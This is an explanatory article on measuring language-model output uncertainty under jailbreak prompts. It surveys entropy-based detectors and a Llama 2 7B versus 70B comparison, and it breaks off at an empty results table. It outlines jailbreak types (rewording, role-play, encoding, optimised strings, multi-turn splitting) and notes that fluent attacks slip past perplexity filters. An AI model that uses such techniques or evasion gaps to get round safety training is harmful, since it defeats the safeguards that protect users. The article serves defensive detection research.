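# How model size affects a language model's output uncertainty under jailbreak prompts

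## Output uncertainty, jailbreak prompts and model size

A large language model produces text by assigning probabilities to what might come next, and its output uncertainty measures how widely it spreads those probabilities. A jailbreak prompt is written to make a safety-trained model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Model size is the number of parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts, so a 7B model has 7 billion of them. Output uncertainty often rises when a jailbreak prompt replaces a plain request, and if it rose reliably, defenders could use it to detect jailbreak attempts. Few of the measurements compare models of different sizes.

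### Tokens and entropy

Language models work on tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words and punctuation marks. At each step, the model uses the prompt and the tokens it has already produced to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities sum to one and form the next-token distribution. A sampling procedure picks a token from this distribution and adds it to the text, and the step repeats. Because the model always computes this distribution, *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) treats uncertainty as innate to these models.

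Entropy condenses a distribution into one number. If the possible tokens have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i .$$

Entropy calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303, or 0.325 nats. If each has a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.693 nats, the maximum for two outcomes. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and about 6.9 nats when a thousand tokens are equally likely.

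The probability of the top token carries less information than the entropy does. If one token has a probability of 0.5 and the other half is split evenly over fifty tokens, the top probability is the same as in the even two-way split above, but the entropy is about 2.65 nats, nearly four times as high. Neither number measures whether the output is true, since a model can put 0.99 on a token that begins a false statement.

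An answer may contain hundreds of tokens, and combining their uncertainties into one figure for the whole answer requires further choices. These choices matter a good deal when answers differ in length.

### Safety training and refusal

In pretraining, developers adjust a chat model's parameters until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. Some of that text is harmful, and a model that has only been pretrained will continue it as readily as any other text. Developers then train the model to follow instructions and, in safety training, to decline certain kinds of request. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers derive a reward from people's preferences between answers and train the model to make the rewarded kind of answer more probable. For a harmful request, the rewarded answer is a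 refusal, typically a brief statement that the model will not help.

Safety training makes refusal very probable on the kinds of request it covered, but it doesn't install a rule, so the model's response to other requests depends on how well the training generalises. *Linguistic Obfuscation Attacks and Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Steindl, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) aptly describes the resulting guardrails as a by-product of training.

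Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, define a jailbreak attack as modifying a forbidden prompt to get an on-topic response to the original. They labelled each outcome by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear, and did not grade the answers for accuracy. They tested models from spring 2023 on 32 harmful requests drawn from developers' own safety tests. GPT-4 answered 3% of the unmodified requests and Claude v1.3 answered none, but the strongest combination of techniques raised those rates to 94% and 81%. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, ran 100 jailbreak prompts, most of them already public, against six open models of 14B to 35B parameters. Four of the models refused every prompt, while Phi-4 answered 24 and Granite 4.1 answered 56. Because a prompt counts as a jailbreak prompt by its purpose, an average over such prompts may mix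 refusals and answers in any proportion.

The techniques fall into a few general types:

- Rewording keeps the request in ordinary language but buries it under rarer synonyms, added words and tangled syntax. Steindl and colleagues studied this type.
- Role-play wraps the request in a fiction, or assigns the model a persona to whom the usual limits supposedly do not apply.
- Encoding writes the request in a cipher, a machine notation or a less common language that the model can still decode.
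- An optimised string is a sequence of tokens that an algorithm has found by search, often using the model's own gradients, because attaching it to a request makes refusal less likely. It usually looks like gibberish.

Attackers combine these freely. They also split a request over several turns of conversation, so that each message looks harmless by itself.

### Two senses of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model learned from and the inputs it now receives. For a chat model, shift from the pretraining data must be distinguished from shift from the safety training data, which covers a much narrower range of text. A prompt can closely resemble text from pretraining but be unlike anything in safety training. The model can then understand and carry out the request, but its training to refuse does not extend to it. Wei and colleagues (2023) call this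 failure mismatched generalisation. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) gives the same account and adds that safety training on limited data tends to overfit to the patterns it contains.

Wei and colleagues gave the same encoded prompts to GPT-4 and to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they describe as the smaller model. GPT-4 answered 34% of them, while GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3% and gave unclear responses to 91%, mostly because it could not interpret the input. GPT-4 had apparently learned the encoding in pretraining, but its safety training had not covered it. The same prompt can thus be out of distribution in different ways for two models, which complicates any comparison between sizes.

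A fluent role-play prompt need not be unusual relative to a model's pretraining data, where fiction and dialogue are common. Whether it is unusual relative to the safety training data depends on what the developers included. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried, and they point to evidence that its developers had trained it against harmful role-play.

Steindl and colleagues explain jailbreaks in general as prompts pushed away from the "aligned distribution", with each round of rewording pushing a little further. They offer this as an intuition and did not measure the distance between their prompts and any training data. Outsiders seldom have the safety-training data needed to do so. A successful jailbreak also does not prove that a shift took place, because Wei and colleagues describe another route, competing objectives, in which the prompt creates a conflict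 between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. If the instructions make a refusal an unlikely continuation, the model may comply even with a kind of request that safety training covered.

### Surprising prompts, uncertain answers and harmful answers

The usual measure of how surprising a prompt is to a model is perplexity. For a prompt of $n$ tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_n$,

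$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right),$$

where $P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 1,000 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a draw from a thousand equally likely ones.

Optimised strings have very high perplexity. Pratap and colleagues cite an earlier finding that it exceeds 1,000 for nearly 90% of the strings from one well-known attack. In the tests of *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), a perplexity filter stopped every optimised prompt but let through all the plain harmful requests, which are in ordinary English. The method fails against fluent attacks. Pratap and colleagues found that the role-play and similar prompts in their collection had perplexity at or below the range of harmless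 text. Their perplexity detector flagged none of 3,000 records at any of five thresholds, although 346 of those records were successful jailbreaks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), on the related problem of instructions hidden in material that a model retrieves, warns that harmless code, web addresses and mathematics can also have high enough perplexity to trigger such a filter.

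A model's uncertainty about its answer is separate from how surprising the prompt is, and the two can move in opposite directions. A page of gibberish is extremely surprising, yet a model may be nearly certain to reply that it does not understand. The prompt "Suggest a name for a cat" is unsurprising but has dozens of good replies. Neither quantity shows whether the answer is harmful, which depends on its content.

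Measurements on real models support this. In *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026) gave each model 50 harmless requests, 50 plain harmful requests and 50 jailbreak prompts. They scored the first ten tokens of each answer with a token-level uncertainty measure that gives more weight to tokens that matter to the meaning. The table gives the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the scores) for three of their eight models.

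| Model | Harmless requests | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreak prompts | Share of jailbreak prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Falcon3 7B Instruct | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0% |
| Vicuna 13B v1.5 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 96% |

Llama 3 had low uncertainty scores when it refused plain harmful requests and much higher scores when it answered jailbreak prompts, which is the pattern a detector's designer would want. Falcon3 refused every jailbreak prompt, and its scores on them were lower than on harmless requests. Vicuna's scores on jailbreak prompts were also low, even though it answered roughly 96% of them. That figure is imprecise because Rubenbauer and colleagues detected refusals by keyword, and Vicuna has no standard refusal phrase.

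They explain the rise in uncertainty as a side effect of safety training, and say this is why a poorly aligned model like Vicuna does not show it. That seems plausible, but models from different families differ in too many ways for this comparison to settle it. For Falcon3, the direction of the change also depends on the baseline. Its uncertainty score on jailbreak prompts is lower than on harmless requests but roughly four times its score on plain harmful requests, even though no attack succeeded.

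### Noise and lack of knowledge

Statisticians divide uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the thing being predicted. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, where a model can do no better than predict a 50% chance of heads, even with more training data. In language, aleatoric uncertainty arises chiefly because many answers, or many wordings of one answer, are equally good. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) points out that a model that has learned a country's capital may still spread its probability over several ways of phrasing the reply. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and better data can reduce it. For example, a model that has not learned the capital may spread its probability over several cities.

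There is a standard formula for the split. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the answer and $\theta$ for the model's parameters, and imagine many versions of the model with different parameters, all equally compatible with the training data. Then

$$H(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(y \mid x, \theta)\big] + I(y; \theta \mid x).$$

The left side is the entropy of the versions' averaged predictions. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_\theta$ on the right is the average entropy of the individual versions, which is the aleatoric part. The mutual information $I$ measures how much the versions' predictions differ, which is the epistemic part. Suppose two versions answer a yes-or-no question. If both give each answer a probability of 0.5, the total entropy is 0.693 nats, all of it aleatoric. If one gives yes a probability of 1 and the other gives no a probability of 1, the averaged prediction and total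 entropy are the same, but all of the entropy is epistemic.

An experimenter normally has only one version of a model. In the case of total disagreement, that version would have zero entropy, and the epistemic uncertainty would be invisible. Training many versions of a large model costs too much, and *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) notes that the disagreement term has no tractable estimator at the scale of language models. That leaves the entropy of one model's outputs. This entropy corresponds to the aleatoric term in the formula, but in practice ignorance raises it too, since a model that does not know the answer often spreads its probability over several answers. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) accordingly classifies variation between sampled outputs as mixed uncertainty. Rubenbauer and colleagues say they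 quantify epistemic uncertainty through output entropy, but this measure cannot isolate it.

Uncertainty scores mix the uncertainty that comes from a question having several valid answers with the uncertainty that comes from a model's lack of knowledge. According to *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), questions with several valid answers raise the scores even when the model answers correctly, so those scores overlap with the scores of wrong answers. Ambiguous questions can have the reverse effect, because a model may settle on one reading and answer it with apparent confidence. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the division into two kinds of uncertainty too crude for language models, but it is good enough to show why entropy is hard to interpret under jailbreak prompts. Entropy alone can't distinguish between a prompt that turns a stock refusal into a long set of instructions, which can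 be worded in many ways, and one that puts the model in a situation its training never covered.

### Larger and smaller models

In one small experiment, Steindl and colleagues compared the 7B and 70B chat versions of Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta. The larger model was less uncertain throughout, but its uncertainty grew by a larger factor under jailbreak prompts.

An increase in entropy can be measured as a difference or as a ratio, and the two can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose a small model's entropy rises from 4 to 6 nats and a large model's rises from 1 to 2. The small model gained more nats, but the large model's entropy doubled while the small model's rose by half. A ratio also depends heavily on the baseline. A model that refuses plain harmful requests in nearly identical words starts with entropy close to zero, so almost any increase will look like a large multiple.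 Does a larger model's uncertainty change more under jailbreak prompts, and if so, is that true in nats, as a ratio, or per token of the answer?

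## How the uncertainty of an answer is calculated

Researchers commonly calculate an answer's uncertainty by either adding up the uncertainty of its tokens or averaging it, and papers often report the two results under similar names. The results can differ greatly when answers vary in length. For example, if a model gives a 100-token answer to one prompt and a 500-token answer to another, both with an average uncertainty of 0.4 nats per token, the totals are 40 and 200 nats even though the averages are equal.

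*A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) sorts the available methods into four families, according to whether they use token probabilities, the model's stated confidence, similarity of meaning between answers, or the network's internal workings. Most of the measures that matter for jailbreak prompts use token probabilities.

### Predictive entropy

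Predictive entropy treats each complete answer as one possible outcome. For a prompt $x$ and possible answers $y$,

$$H(Y \mid x) = -\sum_y P(y \mid x)\ln P(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\big[-\ln P(y \mid x)\big].$$

The right-hand form is the average negative log-probability of answers drawn from the model. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it, and taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum:

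$$-\ln P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{L} -\ln P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens. At 0.4 nats per token, a 100-token answer has a negative log-probability of 40 nats, which means that the model had a chance of about 4 in 10¹⁸ of producing exactly that text. Such tiny probabilities are normal, since almost any long answer could have been worded differently.

Nobody can compute the sum over all answers. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10⁴⁵⁰ different answers of 100 tokens. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, give two ways to estimate the entropy from $S$ sampled answers. They work with groups of models and divide by answer length, but for a single model and without the division the estimates are

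$$\hat H_{\text{chosen}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{t=1}^{L_s} -\ln P\big(y_t^{(s)} \mid y_{<t}^{(s)}, x\big), \qquad \hat H_{\text{full}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{t=1}^{L_s} H\big(P(\cdot \mid y_{<t}^{(s)}, x)\big).$$

The chosen-token estimate uses only the probabilities of the tokens the model picked. The full-distribution estimate uses the entropy of the whole next-token distribution at every step. Both approach the true predictive entropy as the number of samples grows.

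The full-distribution and chosen-token estimates behave differently when there are few samples. If an artificial model always chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, each step has an entropy of 0.325 nats, and a 100-token answer has a predictive entropy of 32.5 nats. The full-distribution estimate gives 32.5 from a single sample, while the chosen-token estimate has a standard deviation of 6.6 nats with one sample and 2.1 nats with ten. In a real model the distributions also vary between sampled answers, so the full-distribution estimate has some noise too. Malinin and Gales still expect it to vary less than their chosen-token estimate, which is more sensitive to which answers are sampled. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) add in *Semantic Uncertainty* that improbable answers dominate the average because their log-probabilities are so large and negative, and a small sample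 may contain none of them.

### Two quantities called entropy

In the two-token model, the entropy of the next-token distribution is the same whichever token the model picks. The negative log-probability of the chosen token is 0.105 nats if the model picks the likely token and 2.303 nats if it picks the unlikely one. The two quantities agree on average over many random draws, but they can differ widely in a single answer.

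Researchers use the terms for uncertainty inconsistently. According to Shorinwa and colleagues, some use "confidence" for a score attached to a particular output and "uncertainty" for a property that does not depend on the output, while many others use the two interchangeably. "Entropy" is also used inconsistently. Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, define predictive entropy as the negative log-probability of one sentence and describe it as an accumulation of token-wise entropy. Averaging this value over several sampled sentences, as they do, gives the chosen-token estimate, but the value for one sentence is not an entropy. *CoT-UQ* (2025), which studies models that reason step by step, likewise calls the chosen token's negative log-probability "token entropy".

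In their study of jailbreak prompts, Rubenbauer and colleagues use a cross-entropy function to calculate what they call token-wise entropy, but their formula gives the negative log-probability of each chosen token. They use greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most likely token. The negative log-probability of that token can never exceed the entropy of the distribution and may be far below it. For example, if one token has a probability of 0.5 and fifty others share the rest equally, the negative log-probability is 0.69 nats and the entropy is 2.65. Their scores for Llama 3, Falcon3 and Vicuna may therefore miss uncertainty spread over many unlikely tokens.

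### Averages over tokens

Per-token entropy is the average entropy of the next-token distributions along an answer:

$$h(y) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} H\big(P(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x)\big).$$

The perplexity of an answer is calculated from the probabilities of its chosen tokens, with the same formula as the perplexity of a prompt. If the average negative log-probability is 0.4 nats per token, a 100-token answer and a 500-token answer both have a perplexity of $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.49.

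An average doesn't show how uncertainty is distributed across an answer. A 100-token answer averages 0.4 nats per token if every token has 0.4 nats, but also if ten tokens have 3.1 nats and ninety have 0.1. In the second case, the ten tokens account for more than three-quarters of the total uncertainty. One alternative, which *CoT-UQ* includes among its baselines, is the lowest token probability in the answer. This measure can reflect a single uncertain token, but it tends to fall as answers get longer because each extra token is another chance of a low probability.

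With several sampled answers, the result also depends on whether we average within each answer first or over all tokens at once. Suppose one answer has 100 tokens averaging 0.2 nats per token and another has 500 tokens averaging 0.6. The mean of the two averages, which Malinin and Gales use, is 0.4 nats per token. The total divided by all 600 tokens is 0.53.

Kuhn and colleagues interpret dividing by length as an assumption that the expected uncertainty of an answer does not depend on its length. This is sometimes roughly true, but a long answer may contain more claims and decisions, in which case dividing by length removes a real difference in uncertainty. In Kuhn and colleagues' tests, the division had a large effect on a question set whose reference answers varied in length and no effect on one whose answers were nearly all single words or short phrases. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues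 (2024) divide by length in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* but concede that doing so has "little theoretical justification".

### Length bias

Uncertainty averaged per token can still vary systematically with answer length. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on translation, school mathematics and summarisation, with 2,000 items from each dataset, and fitted a straight line to uncertainty against answer length. Uncertainty based on the probability of the whole answer rose with length, as expected, because each added token can only lower that probability or leave it unchanged. Perplexity and per-token entropy fell with length, although averaging over tokens was supposed to remove the trend. A plausible reason is that the text already written narrows the choice of later tokens, so long answers contain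 a larger share of tokens that are easy to predict. In translation, output quality barely changed with length, so differences in quality did not explain the trend in uncertainty.

Their correction subtracts the fitted line. If $u(y)$ is an answer's uncertainty score and $|y|$ its length, the corrected score is

$$u_{\text{corrected}}(y) = u(y) - (\alpha|y| + \beta),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the slope and intercept of the line. Suppose the line predicts 0.45 nats per token for 100-token answers and 0.35 for 500-token answers. Two answers at 0.4 nats then get corrected scores of −0.05 and +0.05, and the longer one is the more uncertain for its length. For mathematics and summarisation, where quality does depend on length, Vashurin and colleagues fit a second line to quality and restore that part of the trend. They report that the corrected scores were better at ranking outputs by quality.

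The length correction depends on which answers were used to fit the line. If all the short answers are refusals and all the long ones comply with the request, the correction removes any real difference in uncertainty between refusing and complying, along with the effect of length. Separating the two effects requires including long refusals or short compliant answers in the fit.

Answer length can also distort a comparison between uncertainty measures. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) tested eight measures on question answering with four models and four datasets. Several measures correlated with answer length, some positively and some negatively. Many automatic tests of correctness also depended on length, because they count the words that an answer shares with a reference. Under those tests, answer length alone was competitive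 as an uncertainty measure. It ranked last when a language model judged correctness instead, and that model's judgments agreed better with human annotators than the automatic tests did.

Any factor that affects both the uncertainty score and the label provably biases the comparison between them. Jailbreak experiments can have this bias too. Refusals are usually short and compliant answers long, so a score that varies with length will help separate successful attacks from failed ones even if it does not otherwise measure uncertainty.

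### First-token confidence

First-token confidence avoids the problem of length by using only the opening of the answer:

$$c(x) = \max_v P(v \mid x),$$

where $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary. It is a measure of certainty, so a low value means high uncertainty. It needs no sampling and only the first step of a normal run. If the most likely first token of both example answers has a negative log-probability of 0.4 nats, both have a first-token confidence of 0.67, and nothing that happens in the remaining 99 or 499 tokens can change that. A refusal and a compliant answer may also open with the same token, such as "I", in which case high confidence in it does not show which of them will follow.

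Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, use this quantity to detect jailbreak prompts. They found that Llama models often put a probability close to 1.0 on the first token for harmless and jailbreak prompts alike, which leaves little room to tell them apart. Their remedy is to change the temperature. A model first computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, its probability is

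$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature. Values above 1 even out the probabilities, and values below 1 sharpen them.

Changing the temperature can change which of two prompts a model appears more certain about. In an example from Chen and colleagues, prompt A produces logits of 10, 9 and 1, and prompt B produces 10, 8 and 8. At a temperature of 1, the first-token confidence is 0.73 for A and 0.79 for B, so the model appears more certain about B. At a temperature of 2, it is 0.62 for A and 0.58 for B, so the model appears more certain about A.

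The example also shows that higher confidence does not always mean lower entropy. At a temperature of 1, B has higher confidence than A but also higher entropy (0.67 nats versus 0.58), because B's remaining probability is split between two tokens while A's rests almost entirely on one. Chen and colleagues' detector puts a short encouraging instruction before each prompt, so its scores describe the model's response to a slightly different input.

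### Semantic entropy

The measures so far count "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different outputs. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, counts meanings. The experimenter samples several answers to one prompt and groups those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question, and a separate language model makes that judgement. The probability of a meaning $c$ is the sum over the answers that express it, and the entropy is taken over meanings:

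$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{y \in c} P(y \mid x), \qquad SE(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x)\ln P(c \mid x).$$

In one published example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over wordings is 0.94 nats. The entropy over meanings is 0.33 nats, because the first two answers mean the same thing and their probabilities are added.

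Suppose a model responds to a harmful request with ten refusals, each worded differently. If each wording counts as a separate, equally likely outcome, the entropy is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. If all ten simply decline, they form one group with the same meaning, and the semantic entropy is zero. Suppose instead that six samples refuse and four comply. The semantic entropy is 0.67 nats if the four give the same instructions, and 1.23 nats if each gives different instructions.

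These figures come from counting the samples in each group. Farquhar and colleagues call this the discrete version and used it for GPT-4, whose probabilities they could not access. Their standard version weights each group by the length-normalised probabilities of its answers, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The two versions performed similarly in their tests.

Semantic entropy is reliable only if answers are grouped correctly by meaning, which depends on judging whether one answer entails another. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 generated answers by hand and found these entailment judgements 92.7% accurate on one set of short-answer questions and 95.5% on another. Duan and colleagues examined longer sentences, averaging more than 20 tokens, and judged about 36.7% of the entailment predictions undesirable. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, answers that gave a full date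 were grouped separately from one that gave only the year, which made the model look uncertain about something it had answered consistently.

Jailbreak answers may be hundreds of tokens long, and two that differ in a single step could fail to entail each other. Semantic entropy would then be zero for ten refusals but close to the maximum for ten broadly similar sets of instructions. For longer biographies, Farquhar and colleagues broke the text into factual claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and measured semantic entropy on those questions. This works for factual claims, but it is less obvious how to apply it to instructions or fiction.

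Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, and say that it does not help when a model is consistently wrong. They scored each method by how often it ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a correct one, where guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, and length-normalised entropy over wordings averaged 0.691. The average for semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families, including Llama 2 Chat, and sizes from 7B to 70B. This suggests that semantic entropy ranks answers about equally well within small and large models, but it does not establish that a given score, such as 0.5 nats, means the same thing in both.

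### TokenSAR

TokenSAR, the meaning-weighted measure that Rubenbauer and colleagues adapted for jailbreak prompts, comes from Duan and colleagues. To find how relevant a token is to the meaning, the experimenter deletes it and compares the sentence with and without it. If $g$ is a similarity score between 0 and 1, the relevance of token $i$ in sentence $s$ is

$$R_i = 1 - \big|g(s,\, s \setminus \{i\})\big|.$$

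Dividing each relevance by the sum of them all gives weights that add up to one, and the score is the weighted average of the negative log-probabilities:

$$\text{TokenSAR}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \frac{R_i}{\sum_j R_j}\,\big(-\ln P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)\big).$$

Duan and colleagues use the example answer "density of an object", where "density" carries nearly all the meaning. Suppose the four words have negative log-probabilities of 0.2, 2.0, 0.1 and 0.1 nats. The plain average is 0.6, mostly because of the 2.0 for "of". With weights of 0.85 for "density" and 0.05 for each of the other words, TokenSAR is 0.28. The weights make no difference if every token has the same negative log-probability, so the 100-token and 500-token answers at a uniform 0.4 nats both score 0.4.

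When Duan and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question from OPT-13B, an open model from Meta, tokens of low relevance made up most of the text and most of the total uncertainty. But weighting tokens by relevance brought little improvement on its own. Across four instruction-tuned models and two question sets, TokenSAR scored 0.678 at separating wrong answers from correct ones, where guessing would again score 0.5. The unweighted total scored 0.675 and the length-normalised version 0.644. Another of their methods, which compares whole sampled answers with one another, scored 0.727.

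TokenSAR scores also depend on the similarity function. Duan and colleagues use a neural network that reads the two sentences together with the prompt. Rubenbauer and colleagues leave out the prompt and compare averages of word vectors, which are lists of numbers representing each word's typical use. They chose this method partly because it separated their categories of prompt more widely. However, an average of word vectors ignores word order and may barely change when "not" is deleted, even though the sentence's meaning is reversed. This is a weakness when measuring refusals. Because the two papers use different similarity functions, their scores are not on the same scale.

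### Sampling settings

The settings that control how a model picks its tokens affect most of these measures. The table gives the entropy and the top token's values under four settings for a next-token distribution with probabilities of 0.60, 0.32, 0.06 and 0.02. Top-p sampling, a form of truncated sampling, keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, then rescales those probabilities to sum to 1.

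| Setting | Probability of the top token | Entropy (nats) | Negative log-probability of the top token (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.45 | 1.21 | 0.80 |
| Temperature 1, top-p of 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.43 |

Lower temperatures and truncation reduce the measured entropy, so the entropies of two models sampled under different settings are not comparable. An experimenter may also sample tokens at one temperature and score them at another. If tokens are sampled at temperature 0.5 but scored with the probabilities at temperature 1, the expected negative log-probability is 0.67 nats, which is not the entropy of either distribution. First-token confidence avoids this mismatch because it involves no sampling, but it still depends on the temperature used to calculate it.

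Sampling settings affect semantic entropy by changing how varied the sampled answers are. Kuhn and colleagues found that semantic entropy predicted errors best at a temperature of 0.5, where the answers were varied but still fairly accurate. Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers at temperature 1 with a top-p of 0.9, keeping at most the 50 most likely tokens, and did not find the method particularly sensitive to these details. Both findings concern how well the scores rank answers, so the scores themselves can still rise or fall when the settings change.

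Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it gives the same answer every time. Repeating the run adds no information, and semantic entropy is always zero. The chosen-token estimate of predictive entropy becomes the negative log-probability of one unusually likely answer, so it is low, as are perplexity and TokenSAR. Per-token entropy is still usable because each step has a full distribution, but it covers only the distributions along that one path. Beam search has a related bias because it looks for several high-probability answers and leaves out improbable ones. Malinin and Gales weight each answer it finds by its probability, but this does not add the missing answers.

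A cap of ten tokens per answer gives both example answers a total of 4 nats. With a cap of 300 tokens, the shorter answer stays at 40 nats and the longer one falls from 200 to 120. Caps therefore shrink differences in total uncertainty, and with a very short cap, every average describes only the opening of the answer. Rubenbauer and colleagues scored ten tokens, which are often enough to recognise a stock refusal. For one of their models, a version of Llama 8B trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, the lower and upper quartiles on jailbreak prompts were both 0.81. At least half of its answers therefore had the same score to two decimal places, which may mean that the cap captured only a standard opening. A short cap is worst for semantic entropy, because ten-token fragments often have no complete meaning to compare. It does not affect first-token confidence.

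A small sample makes the chosen-token estimate noisy and tends to make semantic entropy too low. A meaning with a probability of 5% is missing from ten samples about 60% of the time. With ten samples, semantic entropy as Farquhar and colleagues calculate it also cannot exceed ln 10, or 2.30 nats, because the answers can form at most ten groups of meanings. If two models both reach this maximum under a jailbreak prompt, they will appear equally uncertain even if one has far more possible answers.

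## The Llama 2 experiment with 7 and 70 billion parameters

Steindl and colleagues found that the entropy of Llama 2's answers at least doubled on every topic they tested when they replaced a plain harmful request with a jailbreak prompt. The same twelve averages show both a larger relative increase for the 70B model and a larger absolute increase, in nats, for the 7B model.

### The models and the prompts

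Two sizes of one model family are easier to compare than, say, Llama and Vicuna, because they differ in fewer ways. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *Llama 2* that Meta trained both sizes on 2 trillion tokens, with the same vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. Both models divide text into tokens the same way, so a limit of 600 tokens allows them the same amount of text.

The two models still differ in more than size. The 70B model uses grouped-query attention, in which parts of the network share intermediate results to make the model run faster. Its learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, was half that of the 7B model. Neither difference has an obvious connection with jailbreaks. The 70B model is also much more capable. Before chat training, it scored 68.9 on a broad multiple-choice exam, while the 7B model scored 45.3. Steindl and colleagues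 used the chat versions, so their comparison also includes any difference in how well Meta's later conversation and safety training worked on the two models.

Steindl and colleagues began with three harmful requests, about making a bomb, creating and spreading fake news, and setting up a website that promotes white supremacy. They state that the model refuses all three. They then rewrote each request with a method that Zhang, Pan and Yang published in 2023. The method parses a sentence into a tree of phrases, then applies rules that either add words or substitute rarer synonyms and move related phrases further apart. Each rule makes the sentence more complex, and they kept applying rules until the model was unlikely to refuse.

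This rewriting changed the content of the prompts as well as their syntax. The three jailbreak prompts share most of their wording, and all ask for an explanation that covers every necessary step. Two of the original requests already asked for detailed steps, but the one about white supremacy was a simple how-to question. Its jailbreak version therefore asked for more detail than the original, and that topic had the largest rise in entropy in both models. Three prompts are too few to separate the effect of the syntax from the effect of asking for more detail.

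Steindl and colleagues also refer to "the model" without saying whether they developed the prompts on the 7B version, the 70B version or both. If they used only one, they tested the other with prompts they had not adapted to it.

### How they measured entropy

For each prompt, they sampled 25 answers of at most 600 tokens and left all other settings at their defaults. They took the formula for predictive entropy from Kuhn and colleagues but did not group answers by meaning.

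The researchers say only that they computed the entropy "via Cross Entropy". In the later study by Rubenbauer and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the Llama 2 experiment, the cross-entropy function produced the negative log-probability of each chosen token. If the earlier code worked the same way, the results are chosen-token estimates of predictive entropy, but "via Cross Entropy" could also describe the full-distribution estimate.

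The results must be totals over whole answers, not averages per token. With 32,000 possible tokens, the entropy of a next-token distribution cannot exceed ln 32,000, or about 10.4 nats, but the reported means run from 79 to 390. The scores therefore depend on answer length, which Steindl and colleagues do not report.

The default settings are uncertain too. Most researchers download these models from Hugging Face, where a user noticed in the forum discussion *The generation_config.json* that the settings file for the 7B base model had a temperature of 0.9 and a top-p of 0.6. Meta's example code had a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9. A copy of the chat model's settings file in LogitsAI's *Llama-2-7b-chat-hf* matches the example code.

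The choice between these pairs of temperature and top-p can greatly change the entropy. If the next-token probabilities are 0.60, 0.32, 0.06 and 0.02, a temperature of 0.9 with a top-p of 0.6 leaves only the most likely token, so the entropy is zero. A temperature of 0.6 with a top-p of 0.9 leaves two tokens and an entropy of 0.57 nats. Steindl and colleagues don't give the values they used or say whether they scored the answers with the probabilities from before or after these adjustments. Their figures are therefore hard to compare with those from other studies, but easier to compare with each other if both models ran with the same settings.

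### Results

The table gives the mean entropy in nats, plus or minus one standard deviation. "Plain" means the original harmful request, and "simplified" means the jailbreak prompt after the 70B model shortened it.

| Topic | Model | Plain | Jailbreak | Simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
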